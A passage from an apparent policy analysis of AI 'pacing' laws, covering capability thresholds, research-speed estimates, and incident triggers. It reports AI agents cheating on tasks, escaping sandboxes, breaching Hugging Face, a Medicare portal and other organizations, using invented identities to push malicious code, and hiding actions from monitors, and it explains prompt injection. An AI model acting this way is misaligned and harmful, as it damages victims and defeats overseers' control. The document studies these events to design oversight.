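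None of the three figures is simply correct, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model can do it. If evaluators count every cheated attempt as a failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so a company with a less trustworthy model could reach a pacing rule's limit later. A rule based on time horizons should probably treat frequent cheating as a reason to use the higher estimate, or as a separate trigger.

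The test setup can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. A model plays them through a program called a harness, which passes information between the model and the puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's Astra model scored 62.7% with the standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. If a law drew its line at 80%, Astra would have been below it with the first harness and above it with the second.

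The foundation compares companies using the standard harness, which is fair because every model gets the same help. A pacing rule should instead use the higher score, because companies will run their models with the best tools they have, and that score is closer to what the models can do in practice. If a law sets a threshold of "a score of 80% on ARC-AGI-3" without naming the harness, the developer can choose which one to use. Once a model scores 99.9%, the test has no room left to measure the next one, so the rule would need a new benchmark almost immediately.

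### Anthropic's line at twice the speed

Anthropic set itself a threshold based on the speed of its research rather than the score of any single model. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Research speed is a sensible measure because it is close to the feedback loop that pacing is supposed to control. It is also difficult to measure, because a speed-up depends on how fast progress was in the earlier period used for comparison.

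In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident of this in a private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

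METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and published its findings on November 5. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that progress had about doubled, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The estimates that outsiders can see vary widely.

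Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The philosopher Toby Ord got a lower figure from the published scores by treating the jump at Mythos, which came from a much larger training run, as a one-off.

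| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, described by 80,000 Hours | 1.4 | Index, with Mythos as a one-off jump |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 documentation, in Infobae | 1.7 | Index, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR's main index estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Index, with unreleased models |
| METR's range under other assumptions, in Brinsa | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions about how hard the tasks are |
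| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | Index, interviews and redacted evidence |
| Anthropic staff, in The Indian Express | About 12 | Slack polls on their own productivity |

The figure of 12 instead measures how much more productive employees feel, and METR gave it little weight. METR had already criticized Anthropic's use of such surveys in May, when its review of the company's February risk report found that the survey results were weak evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions (METR, 2026). In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code merged instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa calculated that coding agents must have at least doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and even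 if he is right, the company as a whole may not be progressing twice as fast, because faster researchers still wait for training runs. A law that set a limit at "twice the speed of research" would have to specify whether it meant the speed of individual researchers or of the whole company.

Such a rule would also have to specify what caused the speed-up. METR roughly estimates that about 80% of it comes from AI. If progress has doubled and the contributions simply add up, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, which is below two. However, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic then stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the line, given its current pace and what it expected from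 its next models.

No limit took effect as a result. The company said only that it was evaluating the implications. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its scaling policy. On November 30 Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the pretraining delay. These may well have been a response to the speed-up, but he presented the delay as voluntary, and The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the company did it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic had also replaced its old automatic trigger with more flexible responses in February, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Crossing the line therefore committed the company to security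 and monitoring work, but not to slowing down.

The episode also gives a real figure for the lag. If the models of July 15 had crossed the line, outsiders learned of it 113 days later, when METR published, and Anthropic announced its first slowdown measures 25 days after that, a total of about four and a half months. With capability doubling every four months, a line would have to be set at about 46% of the dangerous level to allow for that lag. A regulator dealing with a reluctant company would probably need longer, because METR had an invitation, more access than it had expected and a company willing to help.

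McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, because publishing the evidence for this indicator could speed up research. But the redactions prevent the public from checking the measurement. A legal limit based on research speed would need an official evaluator with a right to see confidential data, even when companies would rather withhold it. Anthropic withheld some information from METR that it considered too sensitive to share.

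### The Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold

After the financial crisis of 2008, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, cut its main interest rate almost to zero. It tried both dates and an indicator to convince businesses and households that borrowing would stay cheap. In August 2011 its rate-setting committee said that the rate would probably stay exceptionally low at least through mid-2013. The committee changed the date to late 2014 in January 2012, and to mid-2015 in September 2012. A later date could mean that the committee expected a weaker economy or that it had become more willing to keep rates low in a strong one. Investors had to guess which, and only the second was a reason to spend.

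In December 2012 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee stopped using a date to indicate how long it would keep its interest rate near zero and used unemployment instead. It would keep the rate there at least as long as unemployment, then just under 8%, remained above 6.5%, provided that it expected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and that long-term inflation expectations stayed steady. If the economy recovered faster than expected, a rise would become possible sooner without any new announcement. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chair, stressed that 6.5% was a threshold and not a trigger, so crossing it would allow the committee to consider raising the rate but would not oblige it to.

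Unemployment then fell faster than the committee had forecast. The committee had described the threshold as consistent with its earlier date of mid-2015, but by February 2014 unemployment was already 6.7%. Part of the fall came from people who had stopped looking for work, whom the official rate does not count as unemployed. Inflation was only about 1%, half the Fed's goal, which was another sign that the economy was weaker than the unemployment rate implied. In March 2014 the committee dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information instead. Unemployment fell below 6.5% the next month, but the committee did not raise interest rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5%.

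The committee was right to doubt the number, since raising rates in the spring of 2014 would have been a mistake on most readings of the economy. But the 6.5% threshold guided expectations only while unemployment was well above it, and the committee abandoned it just as it was about to matter. Unemployment had been a proxy for how many people could still be drawn into work, and it stopped tracking that during the recovery even though nobody had manipulated the figure. AI indicators can stop tracking danger in the same way, as perplexity did when reasoning models arrived, and developers also have an incentive to make this happen.

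A company approaching a threshold will be able to argue, as the Fed did, that the measurement no longer means what it used to, and sometimes the company will be right. The Fed's committee set, interpreted and dropped its own threshold, and Anthropic has the power to do the same with its own. Under a pacing law, someone other than the developer should decide when an indicator has failed, and the old limit should stay in force until a replacement is ready.

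Using several indicators with different weaknesses would also help. Training compute doesn't capture what a model gains by computing for longer on each question, perplexity doesn't measure reasoning, cheating distorts task scores, and estimates of research speed depend on confidential data. If a law tightened its limits whenever any two of the four crossed their lines, a company would have to stay below at least three of them to avoid the tighter limits, which is much harder than training around one test. This rule would produce more false alarms, which would do far less damage if the limit were a 60-day wait than if it were a compute cap.

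## Rules that tighten after an incident

With an incident trigger, legislators don't have to estimate how much capability is dangerous, because something has already gone wrong by the time it fires. But they have to define what counts as an incident, and they depend on somebody noticing and reporting it. AI companies first tried slowing down after incidents in the summer and fall of 2026. OpenAI twice stopped work on its best models after agents got out of its test environments, and Anthropic halted some of its testing and training. No law required either company to do so.

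### What can count as an incident

The narrowest definition of an incident requires harm, such as stolen data or a damaged system. A broader one requires only that an AI agent broke its operator's limits. The broadest also includes near misses.

On October 16, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published definitions of control incidents and near misses in ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and test highly capable agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the agencies use the term "SI control incident" because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". According to the National Law Review, a control incident happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator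 has set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge. A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

In a cybersecurity incident, which US law already defines, a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The agencies' examples outside cybersecurity include unauthorized payments and unauthorized contact with outsiders, neither of which has to hurt anyone. This is a change from the two categories in NIST's *AI incident response sketching problem space*, attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction, which don't cover an agent that breaks out of its limits without doing damage.

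The definition of an incident affects which events of 2026 would have triggered a rule. In July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That attack meets any of the definitions. In September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot, a control incident that did almost no harm. Axios also reports that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the July attack, so a trigger that covered near misses might have been met before the attack happened.

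The definition does not settle whose work should slow down. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute. In 10 of its 122 runs, agents did things online that nobody had authorized. One agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but the human maintainer rejected it. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. The institute ran the models, but they belonged to other organizations. A rule that slows the developer gives companies a reason to refuse outside testing, but under a rule that doesn't, a dangerous tendency in a model has no consequences when an outsider discovers it.

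Operators also set the limits that a control incident breaks, so a company that gives its agents very broad permissions will have fewer control incidents than a stricter company with identical models. A pacing rule would therefore need minimum limits that apply to every operator, or a harm test alongside the control test.

Incidents are also too frequent for each one to trigger a pause. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. His own tally of documented cases is above 80. Even 30 would mean one every four days, or one every 16 days for each company. If each one brought a two-week pause, the four companies would be paused most of the time. That would be a moratorium in practice, and anyone who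 wants one should propose it openly. A pacing rule needs a severity scale, which the agencies also recommend, so that only serious incidents slow development.

### When somebody else gives the instruction

Suppose an agent sorting a company's email opens a message with hidden instructions to forward the customer files to a stranger, and it does so. This is called prompt injection. The agencies treat an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The attacker directed this one, so it is not a control incident, even though the operator never wanted the files sent. It may still be a cybersecurity incident, with the agent as the target.

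This exclusion mostly makes sense for a pacing rule. The rule is meant to respond when AI systems depart from their instructions on their own, whereas an agent that obeys the wrong person is a more familiar security problem. If injected actions counted, a rival or a foreign intelligence service could slow a company down by sending its agents malicious email.

The Mitiga co-founder calls the exclusion a blind spot, because the victim suffers the same intrusion either way. He sells security to such victims, but he has a point. A model that strangers can easily redirect also becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The exclusion also lets a developer blame an injection for something its agent did uninstructed. A rule could deal with this by presuming that an action was uninstructed unless the company can produce the injected text from its logs.

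Mixed cases are harder. Suppose the hidden text asks for one file, and the agent steals an administrator's password to get it. The attacker asked only for the file, so the theft should count as a control incident. The agent chose a forbidden way to reach a goal somebody had given it, much as the July agents did when they broke into Hugging Face to raise a test score.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's three breaches fit the definition. Claude models were doing hacking exercises and had been told that they were in an offline simulation. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, the machines were connected to the internet, and the models broke into three real organizations. The operator had asked the models to hack, but not to hack these organizations. The agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness that human error introduced,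 so the breaches would probably count despite Anthropic's mistake. Counting them would mean that careless testing, as well as badly behaved models, could trigger the rule. That seems right, since careless containment is also a reason to slow down.

### OpenAI's pause after Hugging Face

The attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. The next day it linked the activity to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment. OpenAI told the public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

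OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time. On July 20 it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, adds that the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code "fairly quickly", then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models intended for release.

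According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on August 28, 39 days after the July 20 shutdown, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. Before restarting, OpenAI had to have new safety and security requirements in place, including stronger isolation of risky work and wider monitoring. OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided when it had met them.

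The attack was only part of the reason OpenAI stopped work. The company also cited preliminary evidence that its Astra model, which had played no part in the attack, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. This second reason was an indicator whose threshold OpenAI had published in advance. Because the two reasons overlapped, nobody outside the company can say how long the attack alone would have stopped work.

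OpenAI also adopted an incident trigger for individual runs. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

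### The wider pause in September

On September 20, an agent in a training run got out of an environment that was supposed to keep it offline and reached the public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the run continued for about two and a half hours, although OpenAI had allowed only 30 minutes for its most serious alerts. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that the "kill switch failed". OpenAI also found earlier cases whose seriousness its monitoring had underrated. Some alerts had been misread because the agent did not get the information it was seeking, so it seemed to have failed to get out.

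OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Under conditions quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the company could resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defenses to find weaknesses.

The September escape did far less damage than the July attack, yet OpenAI's announced response was broader. OpenAI explained that its safety case, its argument that training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The escape showed that this assumption was wrong for other runs too. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July were insufficient. The escape came 23 days after OpenAI had judged its new safeguards good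 enough to restart its largest run. A harm trigger would not have responded to the escape, though it was better evidence about OpenAI's containment than many events that cause more damage would be.

Training resumed on October 1. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but that figure counts from the escape. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so it may have been a little shorter. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. After fixing what they found, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That statement does not rule out routes that take some effort.

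OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped, even though the reward signal had correctly penalized the behavior. It planned to start a fresh run instead. This fits a concern in the agencies' October practices that a model punished each time a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore ask companies to choose recovery procedures that don't make future misbehavior harder to detect.

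The public learned about the restart 22 days after it happened, when OpenAI announced it on October 23 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The agencies want companies to verify containment before a restart, for instance by replaying the incident against the new controls, but they leave the decision to restart to the company's senior leadership.

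### Anthropic's halt

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs for incidents of its own and found three breaches, according to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). Anthropic disclosed them on July 30, and the first dated to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

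According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic was still insisting in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. On August 31, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These measures were much narrower than OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures for the breaches. A company that blames its test setup can restart once it has repaired the setup, and outsiders can check that repair more easily than they can check whether a model has become trustworthy.

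None of these pauses followed a published incident trigger. OpenAI said its summer pause carried out a general commitment to respond, "including by slowing or stopping", whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. The commitment does not state which events would count or how long a pause would last. Even the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February, mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), depended on a model's capabilities and not on an incident. Each company decided after the event how much to stop, and could have chosen not to stop at all. The pauses are good evidence that a company can survive stopping frontier training for a week or two, but weaker evidence about a legal trigger, which would also apply to companies that did not want to stop.

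### How long it took anyone to know

An incident trigger can't take effect until somebody learns of the incident. In June, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public drug spending gained unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare portal and opened public and private files. Australian authorities said the agent saw no individual's personal data. OpenAI found out 54 days later, during a review of its models' activity, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government.

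| Case | Event | Company learned | Outsiders learned | Time from event to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | August 11 | Government, September 10 | 84 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 19 | Hugging Face, July 20; public, July 21 | 9 to 10 days |
| Public chatbot (OpenAI) | September 20 | About 15 minutes later | Public, by September 26 | Under a week |
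| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | Late July | Public, July 30 | Three to four months for the first |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July 18 | 72 days later | After that | At least 72 days |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Within about four months | When Google confirmed it | About four months |

The Hugging Face case looks quick compared with the others, but Hugging Face had noticed the attack itself. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI's models had apparently been loose online for days before anyone shut them down.

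The Medicare dates also overlap with OpenAI's summer pause. When the company restarted its largest run on August 28, it had known about the Medicare breach for 17 days, and the Australian government did not hear of it until 13 days later. A regulator with the power to approve the restart would have decided without knowing about the breach. A release condition should therefore require a company to report every incident it knows of before it resumes.

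The agent entered the portal 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had been monitoring for this in June, an incident trigger could have fired before the larger attack. OpenAI kept finding cases after the August review, and by late October it had notified more than 100 organizations.

### Why a company might not look

If reporting an incident leads to a slowdown, a company benefits from hiding incidents, and not looking for them is safer for the company than hiding what it finds. Anthropic's review found three breaches in over 141,000 runs. Under a rule that imposed a pause for each breach, the company would have faced three pauses that it could have avoided by skipping the review. Monitoring also takes substantial resources, as OpenAI's 20% figure suggests. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which a rival that kept quiet would have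 avoided.

The most common reply is to make reporting mandatory. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies have to meet legal duties such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, but that sharing control incidents and near misses with the government is voluntary. It adds that a Senate bill would give big Pentagon AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents. If OpenAI had had to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of finding it, Australia would have known after 57 days instead of 84. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, because a reporting deadline can only start when the company knows.

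NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates formal reports to an authority from the ongoing exchange of safety lessons. A pacing rule could require slowdowns only after formal reports. Companies could then keep telling each other about near misses without triggering a slowdown, and regulators would still learn about them, though more slowly.

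A penalty for hiding incidents deters a company only if hidden incidents sometimes come out. Let C be the cost of the slowdown to the company, q the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and F the extra penalty for having hidden it. Reporting the incident costs C. If the slowdown also applies when a hidden incident comes out, hiding it costs q × (C + F) on average. Reporting is cheaper only when F is greater than C × (1 − q)/q.

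If a company that reports quickly faces only a share r of the slowdown, the penalty F can be lower, but it must still exceed C × (r − q)/q.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Penalty needed if reporters face the full slowdown | Penalty needed if prompt reporters face half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the cost of the slowdown | 4 times |
| 25% | 3 times | Equal to the cost |
| 50% | Equal to the cost | Almost none |

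The chance of discovery matters more than the size of the fine. It was high for Hugging Face, which had caught the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew of it. It was probably low for the Medicare portal. The Mitiga co-founder notes that organizations typically keep access logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Australia heard six days before the logs would have been deleted, and the companies that Google's Gemini breached in May would have found out roughly a month after. Longer log retention by potential victims would be a cheap way to make concealment riskier. So would an anonymous reporting channel for engineers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests such a channel, along with a mandatory federal repository of reports that officials could investigate.

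A company that reports an incident promptly should have to complete the same repair before restarting as one that doesn't. Until the hole in its defenses is fixed, its agents can use it just as easily whether the company reports it within a day or hides it for a month. It would be better to reward prompt reporting with a shorter pause after the repair, or with lower fines. Near misses should probably bring no slowdown, because companies can hide them most easily and regulators would most like to hear about them early.

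Outside evaluators working inside the companies could help both when a company hides incidents and when it doesn't look for them, because they would see the logs without waiting for a report. They tend to find flaws like the vulnerability that could have hidden agents' actions from OpenAI's monitors. How much they can do depends on who sets their terms. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window excluded the Medicare breach and warning signs from weeks earlier. Evaluators with a legal right to choose what they examine could have gone further back, though they would still have to rely largely on the company's own monitoring to sort through hundreds of thousands of runs.

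A company that never monitors its models for incidents can truthfully say that it knows of none, so a fine for concealment will not apply to it. The Eurasia Review article on military AI distinguishes a system that broke its limits from one whose operators lack reliable evidence either way, and it argues that missing evidence should itself lead to reduced permissions. Under a pacing rule based on this idea, a company that could not produce complete monitoring records for its most capable models would face the same limit as one that had reported a serious incident. A company could not avoid the limit by failing to monitor, and an auditor would find it much easier to check whether the records exist than to find an incident that nobody recorded.

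## The argument that crises supply the political will

The political argument for incident triggers is that legislators seldom impose costly limits on an industry except in the short period after a crisis. That leaves too little time to write a good law from scratch, so the law that passes is usually one that somebody had already drafted. A pacing rule designed to tighten after a crisis should therefore get support that a fixed schedule would not.

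Political scientists have good evidence for everything in that argument except its last sentence. They have mostly studied when laws pass, which bears only indirectly on whether a law should contain a date or a trigger.

### The research on crises and lawmaking

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), followed American policy on nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and other subjects over several decades. Policy tended to change little for years and then a great deal in a short time. They argue that a small group of officials, legislators and companies can control an issue as long as outsiders accept its account of what the issue is about. Such a group ran nuclear power while most Americans thought of it as cheap electricity. Once opponents had persuaded the public that it was dangerous, they could challenge the group in the courts, before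 state regulators and in other committees of Congress.

American AI policy before July 2026 fits the quiet phase fairly well. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that a House committee approved the bill without dissent, but the White House sent the state Senate a letter opposing it in February, and the bill died there. Public opinion was not the obstacle, since *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an early 2026 survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. California and New York did pass laws on frontier AI in 2025 without a crisis, but those laws mainly require companies to disclose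 information, and no state had made a developer slow down.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) introduced the idea that crises open a short "policy window". Kingdon interviewed people in and around the federal government about health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and that a major change becomes likely when somebody joins all three. Advocates therefore prepare a proposal, sometimes for years, and wait for a window. The window closes when attention moves on, officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or nobody has a proposal ready.

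Kingdon found, however, that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself and usually strengthens a worry people already had. He also noted that some policy windows open on a schedule, for instance when a program comes up for renewal, so a date can create an opportunity to legislate too.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) asks which events have this effect. It defines a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The last condition is important because it leaves the responsible industry no time to prepare its own account. The Hugging Face break-in meets this condition reasonably well, since most of Congress heard about OpenAI's role when everybody else did. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal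 does not, because OpenAI knew about it for 30 days before telling the Australian government.

Birkland also found that preparation made a large difference. Earthquakes led to sustained changes in US law because scientists and engineers had proposals and kept pressing for them. Hurricanes did far more damage in some years but led to less change, because no comparable group existed for them.

All of this is a reason to legislate after a crisis, but an incident trigger has to be in the law before the crisis it responds to, so legislators have to pass it in calm times or after an earlier crisis. Supporters can reply that a conditional limit is easier to vote for, because a legislator who expects no serious incidents gives up little, and a company that calls its containment sound would find the limit awkward to oppose. They can also reply that the limit would start to bind when the public was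 paying attention, which makes it harder for an industry to get it postponed. By contrast, legislators postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI, which were due on a date when nothing in particular had happened. Both replies are plausible, but nobody has tested either on a law that paces AI.

### A crisis that produced a calendar

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been arguing about oil spill law since the 1970s, mainly over whether a federal law should override state laws that made shipowners pay more. After the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act without a dissenting vote on the final text, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on August 18, 1990, 17 months after the grounding. The Act did not override the state laws.

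So far this supports the argument, including the part about ready-made proposals. In 1973 an international conference rejected a US proposal for double bottoms on tankers. The Act went further and required full double hulls, which put a second layer of steel between the oil and the sea. But Congress used the political will supplied by the crisis to enact a fixed schedule that ran for 25 years and did not depend on future spills. New tankers had to comply almost at once, and old ones had to retire on dates set by their size, age and hull type. Retirements began in 1995. Most single-hull tankers had to leave US waters by 2010, and those that already had a double bottom or double sides by 2015.

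The Act contained something like an incident trigger. It barred any ship that had spilled more than a million gallons after March 22, 1989 from Prince William Sound, where the spill happened. In practice the ban applied to the Exxon Valdez, while the Act's fixed schedule changed the whole fleet.

Later spills shortened a different timetable. Governments had agreed in 1992 on an international phase-out that would have let some single-hull tankers sail into the 2020s. After the Erika broke up off France in 1999, they moved the final date to 2015, and after the Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, they moved it to 2010 for most ships. Governments had to negotiate each change because neither was automatic, but with a timetable already in force, they only had to argue about the dates.

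The political argument for incident triggers is therefore weaker than its supporters want, because if crises supply the will for costly limits, they supply it for fixed schedules as well. A better reason to prefer a trigger is that AI changes faster than oil shipping, so delays in passing a law matter more. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would grow about 19-fold in the 17 months Congress took to pass the Oil Pollution Act. It would grow fourfold even in the eight months between the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting. A trigger already in the law would avoid most of that delay.

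### Whether crises make good laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks that laws made in a crisis usually don't work well. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she examined the act's requirements, such as fully independent audit committees and a ban on companies buying certain consulting services from their own auditors. Most studies available when Congress acted had found that such measures did little good. Congress adopted them anyway, because advocates had promoted them for years and the accounting scandals of the time gave them an opening. Romano's objection is that legislators in a crisis tend to pass whatever somebody has already drafted. She later proposed that financial laws made in a crisis should expire after a fixed period unless Congress renews them, so that legislators have to reconsider them with better information.

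In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), a paper on the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, John Coffee of Columbia Law School argued that a few companies with a lot at stake will normally outlobby millions of investors who each have a little at stake. In his view, only a crisis gets the investors' attention and gives politicians a reason to serve them. Afterwards attention fades, enforcement softens and the industry regains influence. A law that expired after five years would therefore come up for renewal just when the industry was strongest. Coffee would rather pass a flawed law during a crisis and correct it later than wait for a good one that never comes.

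The history of Sarbanes-Oxley fits both Romano's and Coffee's arguments. The Act required outside auditors to check companies' internal financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for small companies, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. Romano can argue that the rule was too expensive and had to be cut back. Coffee can argue that the industry got the rule weakened once the public stopped paying attention, as industries tend to do.

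The dispute is partly about which mistake does more harm, and AI makes both more harmful. Romano's worry about ignorance is stronger for AI than for finance, because a threshold written today may measure the wrong thing within two years, as training compute did. Coffee's worry is stronger too, because a handful of very rich companies would bear most of the cost of pacing while everyone would benefit. A five-year expiry would also be far too slow for Romano's purpose if AI research speeds up as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects. It would make more sense to let the numbers in a pacing law expire quickly while the power to set them stays in force. The old numbers should apply until new ones replace them, because otherwise the industry could escape the limits by delaying the replacement.

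### What the incidents of 2026 produced

Two days after OpenAI's July 21 disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on oversight of frontier developers.

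Alarm about AI in Washington peaked in mid-September. On September 15, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, emphasized the lack of consensus and Donald Trump's opposition to regulation, which turned out to be the right emphasis.

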